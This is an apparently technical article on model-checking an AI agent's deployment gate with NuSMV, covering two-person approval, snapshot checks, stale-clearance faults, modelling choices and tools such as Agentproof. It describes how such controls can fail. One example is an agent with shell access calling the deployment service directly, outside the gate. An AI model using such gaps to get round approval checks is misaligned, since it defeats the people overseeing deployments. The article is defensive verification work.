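There are 18 counterexamples of this length, because the three conditions can become true in six orders and any one of the three can lapse after clearance. A tester who chose six events at random, with four options each time, would have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences and would hit one of the 18 about once in 228 attempts. Longer random tests would find a counterexample more often.

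NuSMV prints only one of the 18, which can mislead whoever repairs the gate. A programmer who sees the trace above might add only a snapshot check at deployment. The workflow would then have 20 reachable states, three of which still break the rule because an approval is missing. The repaired gate would be much like the one in the first example, where reviewer A's withdrawal went unnoticed.

### Three repairs

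The gate can check all three conditions again when the agent deploys. In the model, this changes one line:

```
event = agent & stage = cleared & a & b & s : live;
```

The workflow can now reach only one live state, the one with all three conditions true. With the eight waiting and eight cleared states, this makes 17 reachable states, and none of them breaks the rule. The check at clearance is no longer needed to satisfy the rule, but it may still be useful for telling the agent early that something is missing.

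Alternatively, the gate can check and deploy in a single step, so that the cleared stage disappears:

```
event = agent & stage = waiting & a & b & s : live;
```

This leaves eight waiting states and one live state.

Finally, the gate can lock the approvals and the snapshot once it has cleared the change. In the model, `stage != live` becomes `stage = waiting` in the lines for `a`, `b` and `s`. The workflow can then reach ten states: eight waiting, one cleared and one live.

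| Gate | Reachable states | Deepest level | States that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check at deployment | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| Checks again at deployment | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Checks and deploys in one step | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Locks the values after clearance | 10 | 5 | 0 |

All three repairs still allow a correct deployment, so none of them passes merely because the agent can never deploy.

The lock and the second check depend on different things in the real system, though. The lock stops a reviewer from withdrawing approval in the last minutes before deployment, when a withdrawal may matter most. It also assumes that the snapshot cannot disappear while the lock is on, but a disk failure could destroy it. The second check avoids both problems if the live software leaves no gap between checking and deploying. The model has no such gap because both happen in one step.

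### Searching backwards and proving by induction

NuSMV can also start from the states that break the rule and work backwards towards the initial state. For the original gate, this search starts from the seven bad live states. The first step back reaches the seven cleared states with something missing, the second reaches the cleared state with everything in place, and the third reaches the corresponding waiting state. The search reaches the initial state after six steps, the same distance as before.

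For the gate that checks again at deployment, the backward search ends immediately. A live state with a missing condition has no predecessor except itself, so no initial state can lead to it. The forward search must visit 17 states to establish the same result. Which direction is faster depends on the model, and NuSMV can search in either direction or alternate between them.

Induction can also prove an invariant, without working out the reachable states. The rule must hold in every initial state, and every step from a state that obeys the rule must lead to another that obeys it. The gate with the second check passes this test. The agent can deploy only when all three conditions are true, so no step leads from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it.

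The gate with the lock fails the inductive test even though it never breaks the rule. It fails because of a cleared state in which reviewer A's approval is missing. That state obeys the rule because the change is not live, but the next step can make the change live without A's approval. The workflow can never reach that state, but the inductive test doesn't take reachability into account.

Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, in *NuSMV 2.5 Tutorial*, give a numerical example of the same failure. A counter runs from 0 to 7 and starts again, and the rule is that its value stays between 0 and 12. Induction fails because a counter at 12 would go to 13, although the counter never gets to 12. The stricter rule that the value stays between 0 and 7 passes, and the original rule follows from it. For the gate with the lock, a suitable stricter rule is:

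```
INVARSPEC stage != waiting -> (a & b & s)
```

It requires the three conditions in the cleared stage as well as after deployment. The gate enters the cleared stage only when they are true, and the lock then keeps them true, so the induction succeeds.

NuSMV also has a complete version of the method, which checks longer runs of states instead of single steps. For the gate with the lock, one more step is enough. No other state leads to the cleared state with A's approval missing, so no run of three different states can end in the violation. An engineer who uses only the simple version should treat a failed induction as "undecided", because the two-state sequence NuSMV prints may start in a state that the workflow cannot reach.

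### Checking LTL formulas with an automaton

For a general LTL formula, NuSMV looks for an infinite trace that breaks it:

1. NuSMV negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the negation is true.
2. It runs the automaton and the model in step, so that a combined state consists of one state of each.
3. It searches the combined system for an infinite trace that the automaton accepts. Any such trace is a counterexample, and if there is none, every trace of the model satisfies the original formula.

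The negation of the release rule is `F (stage = live & !(a & b & s))`. An automaton for it needs two states, "looking" and "found". It starts in "looking", switches to "found" at the first live state where `a`, `b` or `s` is false, and stays there. It accepts a trace if it is in "found" infinitely often. The original model has 17 states that satisfy the rule, which pair with "looking", and seven that violate it, which pair with "found". The workflow can therefore reach 24 of the 48 possible pairs. The counterexample is the earlier six-step trace with its last state repeated forever.

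This adds nothing for an invariant, but the same method works for liveness. Take `F (stage = live)`, which requires every change to go live eventually. Its negation is `G (stage != live)`, and a one-state automaton can accept the traces that never enter a live state. Sixteen model states are left, and any loop among them is a counterexample. One occurs at the beginning, when the agent asks to deploy an unapproved change, the gate refuses and the state stays the same. The formula is false, as it should be, because a change that the reviewers reject must not go live.

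Since the combined system is finite, an infinite accepted trace exists only if a reachable loop passes through an accepting state. NuSMV therefore has to find both a loop and a path to it, which is usually more work than finding a bad state. The printed trace can also include variables added by the automaton.

NuSMV has two keywords for fairness assumptions. `JUSTICE p` restricts the search to traces on which p is true infinitely often, and `COMPASSION (p, q)` restricts it to traces on which q is true infinitely often if p is. For the restore job, weak fairness is `JUSTICE (!canRun | run)` and strong fairness is `COMPASSION (canRun, run)`. The manual warns that NuSMV ignores fairness when it checks an `INVARSPEC`, and that a model with `COMPASSION` must not contain input variables, although the program does not enforce this. To use strong fairness in the release model, an engineer would have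 to turn `event` into an ordinary variable, which would give the model 96 states.

### Decision diagrams

NuSMV describes a whole set of states by a formula, because large models have too many states to list. For example, after depth 3 of the search above, the workflow has reached eight states, and the formula `stage = waiting` describes all of them. After depth 8, it has reached every combination, so the formula is "true", which is shorter even though the set is bigger.

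NuSMV stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that end in "true" or "false". The diagram for `a & b & s` tests `a` first and goes straight to "false" if the answer is no. Otherwise it tests `b`, and then `s`, in the same way. It uses three tests, while a truth table would need eight rows. Larger diagrams save more because branches that lead to the same remaining tests share one copy of them. If every diagram tests the variables in the same order, equivalent formulas always have the same diagram, so NuSMV can easily tell when a new level has added nothing.

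The transitions also have a diagram, over the current and next values of each variable. To find the successors of the current set of states, NuSMV combines this diagram with the set's diagram and removes the current values. The result describes all the successors, and NuSMV computes it without handling states one at a time.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. One example is the condition that ten yes-or-no variables keep their values in a step. Its diagram has 32 nodes, counting the two endpoints, if each variable's current and next values are adjacent in the order, but 3,071 if all ten current values come before all ten next values. The second diagram is larger because it needs a separate branch for each combination of current values before it tests any next value. NuSMV chooses an order by default, but users can supply their own or let the program rearrange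 the variables as it runs. For some functions, such as multiplication, no order keeps the diagram small.

### Bounded search

NuSMV's other main technique uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula of propositional logic true. Bounded model checking asks the solver for a counterexample of a given length k. If x₀ to xₖ are copies of the model's variables, one for each position in the trace, the question for an invariant is whether this formula has a solution:

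Initial(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ Bad(xₖ)

A solution gives the value of every variable at every position, so it is a counterexample. In the release model, each state takes five bits (three for the conditions and two for the three-valued stage), and each event takes two more. A search of length 6 has seven states and six events, so it involves 7 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 47 yes-or-no variables, plus any auxiliary ones the conversion adds. For rules that only an infinite trace can break, the formula also requires the last position to equal an earlier one, so that the trace loops.

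NuSMV tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a maximum. The original release model has no counterexample of length 0 to 5, and at length 6 the solver finds one of the 18. If the engineer sets the maximum to 5, NuSMV reports six times that it has found no counterexample and then stops, even though the gate is still faulty. Cavada and colleagues say in the tutorial that such a result leaves the truth of the formula undecided and shows only that any counterexample must be longer.

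The default maximum is 10, which is enough here but not for a gate with eight or more conditions. With n conditions, the shortest violation takes n + 3 steps: n to make them all true, one to clear the change, one for a condition to lapse and one to deploy. A gate that requires eight conditions, such as passed tests and a free maintenance window in addition to the approvals and the snapshot, has its first violation at step 11, so a default bounded search would miss it.

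A bounded search that finds no violation proves an invariant if its maximum depth is at least that of the deepest reachable state. For the gate that checks again at deployment, that state is at depth 7. However, the engineer needs a complete search or a separate argument to know this depth.

Bounded search is still valuable for finding faults in large models, because building its formula does not require the set of reachable states. Pakonen, in *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, an online collection last updated in May 2026, presents 22 faults that NuSMV exposed in real industrial control logic ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control). One involved a controller for railway points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. The model had 784 function blocks, the graphical elements from which engineers draw such logic, and a bounded search found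 a counterexample with only four steps:

1. The points move to end B, and the controller locks them there.
2. The controller goes offline, and a maintenance worker moves the points to end A by hand.
3. The controller comes back online while it is receiving conflicting requests for A and B.
4. The conflict ends, but the points stay locked because the controller's memory still has them at B.

Like the release agent's gate, the controller acts on a stored value that is no longer true. Pakonen observes that test writers would not easily think of this combination of unlikely and unrelated events.

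### How the cost grows

A forward search that lists states individually visits each state and transition once. The original release model has 24 states with four possible events each, or 96 transitions. CTL checking takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. For LTL, the bound is the model's size times 2 to the power of the formula's length, because each temporal operator can double the size of the automaton. The fresh-approval rule for two reviewers has five temporal operators, so it could multiply the number of states by up to 32. Most practical formulas are short enough that this factor matters little.

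The size of the model matters more. Cimatti and colleagues explain in their course that the computation needed grows linearly with the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of components. Engineers call this exponential growth state explosion. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, and a counter multiplies it by the number of values the counter can take.

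| Version of the release model | Combinations of values |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 |
| Ten conditions instead of three | 3,072 |
| An hourly 24-hour timer for each approval | 13,824 |
| A minute-by-minute 24-hour timer for each approval | 49,766,400 |
| Five changes under review, sharing one snapshot | 497,664 |
| Ten changes under review, sharing one snapshot | about 124 billion |

If the company's approvals expire after a day, the timer that counts hours is probably precise enough, and the one that counts seconds multiplies the number of combinations by 3,600 with no useful gain in precision.

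Decision diagrams and SAT solvers can often handle this many states, but the underlying problem is still hard. For a model written as a program, even checking an invariant is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, neither the number of states nor the number of components reliably predicts the effort. One of Pakonen's models has 19 blocks and 2.7 × 10¹⁷ reachable states, while another has 57 blocks and only 5.5 × 10⁸.

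Before checking a rule, NuSMV can reduce the model by removing every variable that cannot affect the rule, directly or through other variables. For example, it would remove a variable for the agent's progress messages if no other line depended on it. According to the manual, a counterexample from the reduced model may not be a valid trace of the full one, so it is worth replaying it on the full model.

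### NuSMV and nuXmv today

NuSMV's home page lists 2.7.1, from September 2025, as the latest version. NuSMV's *Version 2.7.1* (2025) describes it as a minor release that fixes a macOS compilation problem. Version 2.7.0 came out in October 2024, nine years after 2.6.0. Its announcement, NuSMV's *Version 2.7.0* (2024), describes mostly maintenance and includes a request that users consider switching to nuXmv, the successor program from Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), an Italian research institute.

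nuXmv accepts models with unbounded integers and real numbers, which have infinitely many states. For finite models, it offers newer algorithms based on SAT solvers. nuXmv's *Features* lists several, including IC3, which looks for a stricter rule that makes an inductive proof succeed. The engineer would then not have to find the extra condition for the gate with the lock by hand.

The most recent version of nuXmv appears to be 2.2.0. FBK's *New API and bug fixes* announces a C programming interface, with a Python one to follow, and a new option for checking LTL. The interface's documentation is dated 2 April 2026 (FBK, 2026). A company could use such an interface to run the check automatically whenever someone edits the gate.

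NuSMV's open-source licence allows companies to use it commercially, whereas FBK distributes nuXmv only as a compiled program for non-commercial or academic purposes and asks anyone with other plans to get in touch. NuSMV should be enough for a model with 24 states, or even a few million.

### Two switches in the same instant

The closest parallel to the release agent in Pakonen's collection is a safeguard for a system with several redundant channels. An operator can inhibit a channel by turning a switch, which takes the channel out of service. The channel then sends a signal to the others that prevents an operator from inhibiting them too. For two channels, the rule is an invariant:

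```
G !(INH_1 & INH_2)
```

The original model had 118 blocks and 2.2 × 10²⁴ reachable states. Visiting the states one by one, at a billion per second, would take about 70 million years. NuSMV found that the rule was false.

The signals between the channels arrive one processing cycle late. If operators turn both switches in the same cycle, each channel still has the other's signal from the cycle before:

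| Cycle | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | What channel 1 receives about channel 2 | What channel 2 receives about channel 1 | Inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | in service | in service | neither |
| 2 | on | on | in service | in service | both |

Each channel performs its check correctly but uses information that is one cycle old. The release agent's gate has the same flaw when it uses a clearance from an earlier step.

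Pakonen's collection contains only faults that somebody found, so it cannot show how many model checking missed. Pakonen's *Model-Checking I&C Logics* reports that model checking had exposed 66 confirmed design issues in Finnish nuclear projects by 2020.

The release agent's model allows only one event per step, and a model built that way would not have revealed the switch fault. If only one operator could act per cycle, the first channel's signal would always arrive before anyone turned the second switch, so NuSMV would have reported that the rule holds.

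## Choices in building the model

Limiting the release model to one event per step is one of many decisions an engineer makes before running NuSMV. NuSMV may pass a faulty gate if the model omits something the real workflow can do, or raise a false alarm, a counterexample that could never happen, if the model includes something the workflow can't do. Investigating a false alarm takes somebody an afternoon, but a wrong pass can go unnoticed until the agent deploys something.

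### Letting the language model choose freely

The release model lets the agent request its next action in every state. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe this approach, which embeds the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may give any answer.

The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows every trace of the real system and perhaps more. If a safety rule passes in such a model, it also holds in the real system:

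1. Suppose the real system could break the rule. Then some finite stretch of a real run is a bad prefix.
2. The model allows everything the real system can do, so it allows this stretch too.
3. NuSMV would therefore have found a violation. Since it found none, the real system can't break the rule.

This argument does not depend on how the language model works, so a passing result still holds after a change of prompt or language model, provided that the agent keeps the same tools. The argument fails if the agent can take an action that the NuSMV model omits. For example, an agent with a command line might call the cloud provider's deployment service directly, but a NuSMV model that contains only the "deploy" tool call has no trace in which this happens.

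Liveness rules are different. Take `G (stage = cleared -> F stage = live)`, which requires every cleared change to go live eventually. It fails in the original release model because the agent is free never to ask again, although a real agent would probably deploy within seconds. A fairness assumption that the agent keeps acting makes the rule pass, but it also removes traces, so the model may no longer include everything the real system does. An agent that reaches its length limit, or stops to wait for an answer from its operator, produces a run that the model excludes. (A liveness pass without any such assumption would carry over to real runs that continue forever, though not to a crash that the model omits. With free choice, such passes are rare.)

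In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) wrote their assumptions into the formula, so a reader can see exactly what the result depends on. They checked a program that steers satellites into formation and showed that if the planning software answers every request, and every plan the satellite carries out succeeds, then the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position.

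Possibility rules such as `AG EF restored` don't carry over either, because the path to restoration may exist only in the model.

Free choice can also cause false alarms. Dennis and colleagues point out that it can introduce states that the real decision process would rule out. With a language model, such an alarm is often worth keeping. If only a sentence in the prompt stops the agent from deploying before it runs the tests, the counterexample shows that the gate doesn't enforce that order. Adding the test result to the gate's conditions removes the alarm.

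Some researchers model the agent's choices more closely. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that checks actual language models on tasks where each choice depends only on the current state. The tool fixes the random seeds so that the same input always gives the same output. *ProbGuard* (2025) treats an agent as a system whose next state is probabilistic and, according to Dantas and colleagues, learns the probabilities from recorded runs. Unlike free choice, these methods can measure how a particular agent tends to behave, but their results may not apply if the language model or task changes. Free choice therefore suits a rule that the gate is supposed to enforce.

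### How much happens in one step

Suppose the real gate contains these two lines:

```
if approved(A) and approved(B) and snapshot_valid():
    deploy()
```

Engineers reading the same code could reasonably model the check and the deployment as one step or as two. Modeling them as one step produces the repaired gate without a cleared stage, while separating them produces the original faulty gate. NuSMV returns opposite results for the two models.

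The choice depends on whether anything can change between the two lines. If the database locks the approvals and the snapshot until `deploy()` has finished, the two-step model raises a false alarm. Without a lock, the one-step model misses a real fault. Even the first line may need several steps, since reviewer A could withdraw approval while the gate is looking up reviewer B.

Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use". *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of it in small devices such as fire sensors. A device can measure its own memory to prove which program it holds, but malware may have replaced that program after it ran and before the measurement.

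Dennis and colleagues used a coarser model to keep their check manageable. They treated reasoning as instantaneous, so the satellite program's inputs could change only when the program took an action. The model therefore has no trace in which a thruster fails while the program is deciding what to do.

For a safety rule, splitting an action into two steps is usually safer than modeling it as one, because the model still includes the runs in which nothing happens between the steps. The split can cause false alarms. It also adds states, so engineers generally split an action only where another person or program could act partway through.

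### Which data the model keeps

The release model has one yes-or-no variable for each reviewer, and only reviewer A's events can change `a`. Suppose the real gate merely counts approvals, so that one person, Ana, can approve twice. The model has no trace in which this happens because two yes-or-no variables can't show who gave each approval. The engineer has to record names:

```
VAR
  approver1 : {none, ana, ben};
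  approver2 : {none, ana, ben};
INVARSPEC stage = live ->
  (approver1 != none & approver2 != none & approver1 != approver2)
```

If the gate tests only that neither variable is `none`, NuSMV can now find a violation in five steps: Ana approves, Ana approves again, the backup job takes a snapshot, the gate clears the change and the agent deploys it.

Versions cause a similar problem. A model can't count edits without limit, so an engineer might use a single bit that flips at every edit and store its value when the reviewers approve. Suppose the agent must follow each code edit with a changelog edit, and the gate never compares versions.

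| Event | Real version | Current bit | Approved bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent edits the code | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent edits the changelog | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent deploys | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The reviewers approved version 1 and the agent deployed version 3. A rule that compares the two version bits passes, and since edits always come in pairs, NuSMV will never find a violation. The bit can also cause a false alarm if the real gate compares complete versions but the modelled gate compares bits. The fresh-approval rule then fails in the model on a deployment that the real gate would refuse.

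One Boolean variable per reviewer works better than a counter from 0 to 3, which fails at the fourth edit. The variable becomes true at every edit and false when that reviewer approves. It records whether the change has been edited since that approval, which is all the rule needs, and it works for any number of edits.

Amounts and measurements need to be grouped into ranges. If the company requires a second approval for payments above $10,000, a model with the two values "small" and "large" is enough, as long as the boundary between them is also $10,000. With a boundary at $5,000, "large" would include some payments that need a second approval and some that don't. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning*, present MELA, a method that learns NuSMV models from recorded runs of a system and places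 the range boundaries where the system's behaviour changes. For one set of recordings from a program that detects network attacks, the model learned with MELA had three states, while a model with the same number of input symbols but ranges of equal width had 290.

Leaving data out of the model entirely can cause false alarms. *Solving reachability problems on data-aware workflows* (De Masellis, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan process in which students can request at most 30,000 and only requests above 100,000 go to the bank's committee, so no student loan can reach the committee. A model without the amount would let student loans through to the committee, so the rule "no student loan goes to the committee" would fail even though the real process satisfies it.

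Leaving out data can also hide faults in a workflow. In another of their examples, a task writes a value that prevents the process from ever finishing, but YAWL, a workflow tool whose verification ignores data, wrongly reports that the process can always finish. Including data makes verification harder, though. De Masellis and colleagues compared three solvers, including nuXmv, and found that data dramatically affected both their speed and whether they returned a result.

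### Which faults can occur

The model needs an outcome in which a call takes effect but no reply arrives. Suppose the agent sends a payment and the bank carries it out, but the bank's reply gets lost. The orchestration layer waits 30 seconds and sends the payment again, so the bank makes two transfers on one pair of approvals. NuSMV can't find this trace if every call in the model either succeeds or fails cleanly. A common repair is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the bank ignores repeats, and the model then has to record which numbers the bank has received.

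The gate has to send the payment and mark the approvals as used, and the order matters if it can crash between the two. If it sends the payment first and then crashes, the approvals still look unused after the restart. If it marks the approvals first and then crashes, the reviewers have to approve again, but dual control isn't broken. If the model leaves out a crash between the two operations, both orders pass the check.

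The release model doesn't need a separate event for an expired approval because a withdrawal already has the same effect on `a`. One event can represent several causes if the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

Retries are harder to model when a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies workflows in which such a repair reopens finished steps and restores their allowance of attempts. If each step has its own limit on repairs, two steps can send work back to each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead set one limit, R, on repairs across the whole workflow, so the total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' allowances. With three steps of four attempts each and two repairs, the bound is 3 × 12 = 36, compared with 12 without repairs. If an engineer assumes that a finished step stays finished,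 NuSMV could report that the workflow always ends even though the real one can loop.

Adding faults to a model quickly increases the number of states and the time a check needs. When Dennis and colleagues excluded thruster failures, checking whether a satellite reached its position took 33 states and ten seconds. A similar check in which any of three thrusters could break took 16,609 states and 79 minutes. For a more demanding formula about repairs, they allowed only one thruster to break because the check became too large with all three. They state this restriction, and the result does not cover a failure of either of the other two thrusters.

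The analysis still led them to add plans for cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair, or a new fault report that arrives after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre.

A model can also contain too many faults. If every restore job may fail any number of times, no rollback request is certain to succeed, and the request rule fails for every design. An engineer can limit failures to, say, two per run, but a pass then covers only runs with at most two failures.

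### How many changes run at once

A model with a single change can't show a gate combining reviewer A's approval of one change with reviewer B's approval of another. Two changes are enough to expose that fault, but exposing other faults takes more than two.

Suppose the backup store keeps only the two newest snapshots, and every deployment has its own snapshot that must last until the rollback period ends. With one or two changes in the model, the retention rule passes. With three, the third snapshot can replace the first before its rollback period ends. In general, if a store has room for n snapshots, the model needs at least n + 1 changes to show the fault. Three complete copies of the release model have 24³ = 13,824 combinations of values, which is still small. No fixed number of changes is enough for every workflow, so the engineer has to look for limits in the software, such as the length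 of a queue, and include enough changes to exceed them.

Dennis and colleagues avoid some of this work by checking one agent at a time. In one example, a search robot tells a lifting robot where it has found a trapped person. They use the model checker to show that the searcher sends a message when it finds somebody, and separately that the lifter acts on any message it receives. If messages always arrive, the lifter will therefore act whenever the searcher finds a person. In their satellite example, they took the possible messages from the other agents' code, so the results don't cover corrupted messages or messages from unknown senders. An engineer could treat a shared deployment queue in the same way, by modelling one change in detail and letting the rest of the queue alter the shared data arbitrarily.

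### Where the model comes from

An engineer wrote the release model by hand after reading the gate's code. Any misunderstanding of the code carries over into the model, and the model becomes outdated as soon as somebody edits the gate. Some projects avoid translating the code by hand.

Dennis and colleagues checked the satellite's decision program itself, so they only had to model its surroundings. They ran the program in a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try another input, so it explores every combination of the inputs they allowed. Checking a program directly is usually much slower than checking a separate model of it. They could do it because the program, unlike a language model, consists of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The results concern the program's beliefs, so concluding that a satellite really is in position also requires showing that its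 sensors are correct. A gate's code could in principle be checked the same way, and the result would likewise depend on whether the approval database is correct.

Engineers can translate a hardware design into a NuSMV model automatically. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a circuit that monitors a small processor and records whether a requested program ran from first instruction to last without interruption. They wrote the design in Verilog, a hardware design language, and used Verilog2SMV to convert it into NuSMV's language. They produced the circuit from the same Verilog design, so nobody had to rewrite it for the check.

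| Design | Lines of Verilog | LTL rules | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing circuit that proves what is in memory | 481 | 10 | 0.4 seconds | 13.6 MB |
| With the new circuit that proves execution | 1,385 | 20 | 183.6 seconds | 280.3 MB |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues attribute the increase to five variables that the new rules introduced. Their check does not cover the processor itself, which they assume works as specified. For example, they assume that it turns on the interrupt signal whenever an interrupt occurs.

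An agent's orchestration layer usually has no such direct translation into NuSMV. Agentproof extracts the workflow graph automatically, and language models can now write formal models from code. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) mentions Specula, which does this for TLA+, another modelling language. The translation then needs its own check.

MELA learns from recordings instead, which can lead to both false violations and missed ones. The learning method merges states that look alike, so the merged model may contain runs that nobody observed. When NuSMV reports a violation, Ayoughi and colleagues check the rule again on a model built from the recorded runs without merging. If the violation disappears, they attribute it to the merging. Violations can be missed because the recordings contain only events that have happened. If no reviewer has ever withdrawn approval after clearance,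 the learned model may have no trace that exposes the faulty gate.

Recordings can also be used to test a handwritten model. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, replays traces from an agent system called Antahkarana through its model, and the software build fails if the model rejects one. If the model rejects a real trace, it is not an over-approximation. Soni reports that the model accepted one million synthetic legal traces and rejected a deliberately illegal one. Synthetic traces are weaker evidence about the live system than recordings from it would be.

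### Vacuous passes

A single wrong character can make the release rule pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the engineer writes `=` instead of `!=` in the line for the snapshot:

```
next(s) := (event = backup & stage = live) ? !s : s;
```

The backup job can now take a snapshot only after deployment, and the agent can't deploy without a snapshot. The reviewers can still approve and withdraw, so the model has four reachable states, all of them waiting. NuSMV reports that `stage = live -> (a & b & s)` is true. The rule holds only because `stage` is never `live`, which is called a vacuous pass. Even the gate with no check at deployment would pass.

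The remedy is to check one more rule and expect it to fail:

```
INVARSPEC stage != live
```

In the correct model, NuSMV prints a counterexample to this rule that reaches deployment in five steps. In the model with the typing error, the rule passes, so the engineer can see that no deployment is possible.

Vacuous passes are common. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's environment. Language models can also write formulas that pass vacuously, and *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the specifications they write, tests for this.

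MELA automates the extra check. For a rule of the form `G (p -> q)`, it also checks `G !p`, which passes if p never occurs in the model. Ayoughi and colleagues say this may happen because the recorded runs didn't cover the situation, in which case the engineer should collect more, or because the real system never enters it. For the release agent, the cause could be a typing error in the model or a real backup job that lacks permission to take snapshots.

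### Deliberately broken models

A model in which the agent can deploy may still leave part of a rule untested. If `a` starts true and never changes, the agent can deploy, so the extra check gives the expected counterexample. But the model then has no state in which reviewer A's approval is missing.

An engineer can detect this by deliberately putting a fault into the gate. The table starts from the gate that rechecks all three conditions at deployment.

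| Change to the gate | Reachable states | States that break the rule | Shortest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0 | none |
| No check of `a` at deployment | 18 | 1 | 6 steps |
| No check of any condition at deployment | 24 | 7 | 6 steps |
| No check of `a` at clearance | 17 | 0 | none |

If `a` is always true, removing its check at deployment produces no counterexample, so the engineer knows something is wrong with the model. The change in the last row is harmless because the second check still catches a missing approval. Before running the test, an engineer therefore has to work out which changes should break the rule.

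Soni makes such tests a fixed requirement. Antahkarana includes a model of an agent that plans and calls tools, with 273 reachable states and five invariants:

- Every tool call needs a permission token.
- The agent stays within its budget.
- It can't grant itself the authority to write.
- When it forgets a fact, it also deletes whatever it derived from that fact.
- It honours its obligations even when they conflict with something else.

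All five properties hold in every reachable state. Soni also supplies five deliberately broken versions of the model, and the checker finds a shortest counterexample for each. The checker is Soni's own program, not NuSMV, so these tests help show that it can detect violations. In a related model of the system's permission tokens, the broken version that lets an agent use a token twice fails after five steps. The test suite runs that model's broken versions too, so a later edit that made the checker pass everything would fail the tests. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests and that the models exclude the learned parts of the system.

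A checker that catches five known faults may still miss a sixth. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this problem in programs that decide whether an agent has finished its work. In a catalogue of agent workflows that had already shipped and passed review, they found 47 checks that could pass anything. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled those in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown source. After repairing the checks, they tested them on 209 deliberately damaged versions of the agents' work, and the checks accepted none. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged versions.

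## What has been checked in agent workflows so far

No published study appears to have checked two-person approval and rollback readiness together in NuSMV for an agent workflow. The closest studies search workflow graphs for paths that skip a human, test recorded runs against LTL formulas, or use language models to write the NuSMV model. Other researchers have written formulas or designs but have not yet checked them. Almost all of these researchers call their work "verification", which can mean anything from searching every path to checking a single recorded run.

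### Searching the workflow graph

Many engineers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries for defining a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a pause for a human, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. Xavier and colleagues built Agentproof to extract these graphs directly from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Their main argument for using it instead of NuSMV is that nobody has to write a model by hand. They say that translating even a small graph for a general model checker takes hours. Their translation of an eight-node email workflow for SPIN, another model checker, is about 60 lines long.

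Agentproof makes six structural checks on a graph:

- Every exit is reachable from the start.
- Every reachable node leads to some exit.
- Only exits lack an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a branching node has the label "conditional".
- Every tool node names its tools.
- The graph contains a human node, if the user requires one.

For rules about order, it searches the graph combined with the policy's automaton, much as NuSMV does for LTL, but it handles only safety rules and lists the combined states one by one.

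Xavier and colleagues checked 18 workflows they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. In the email workflow, the node that drafted replies to normal-priority mail had no edge to the sending node, so those replies were never sent. A brainstorming workflow put its agents in a loop with no exit. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human node. The team acknowledges that these shares don't show how common the faults are in companies' workflows, because it included known bad patterns on purpose.

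Xavier and colleagues sorted the findings into correct, false and arguable, and calculated precision from the first two groups only. They report 75% precision for the human check, with one false alarm, which implies that three of the ten findings of a missing human node were correct and six were arguable. Some of the workflows did low-risk work that may not need a human.

The team also evaluated 15 policies in two ways, by searching the graphs exhaustively and by generating ten random traces per workflow. The graph search found the same violations of the forbidden-tool and follow-up rules as the traces, and only one more. In one workflow, an email draft could miss its human review, but only on a path that none of the random traces covered.

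Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The structural checks took 104.7 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, hundreds of times larger than any of the 18 workflows. That time does not include checking the policies.

Neither human check verifies dual control. The basic one tests only whether the graph contains a human node, so a release workflow would pass if a person approved the release notes while the agent deployed the code on another branch. The optional check of every path to a sensitive tool would catch this, but one person is still enough to satisfy it.

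In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a node called `manager_signoff` as a language-model step and raise a false alarm. It would also count `humanize_reply` as a human gate, even if that node uses a language model to make a message sound friendlier. The second mistake is worse because it can hide a missing approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's own pause markers instead.

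Agentproof also treats every branch as possible, regardless of its condition. For a safety rule, this over-approximation is sound as long as the extracted graph is complete, but it can cause false alarms, and the team did not measure how many. If a running agent changes its graph, as some frameworks allow, the earlier result no longer applies.

A graph of steps also has no variables for approvals or snapshots. The release agent's faulty gate would appear as a chain of preparation, review, clearance and deployment, and would pass the check. Someone would have to draw each possible lapse of an approval or snapshot as a node before Agentproof could account for it.

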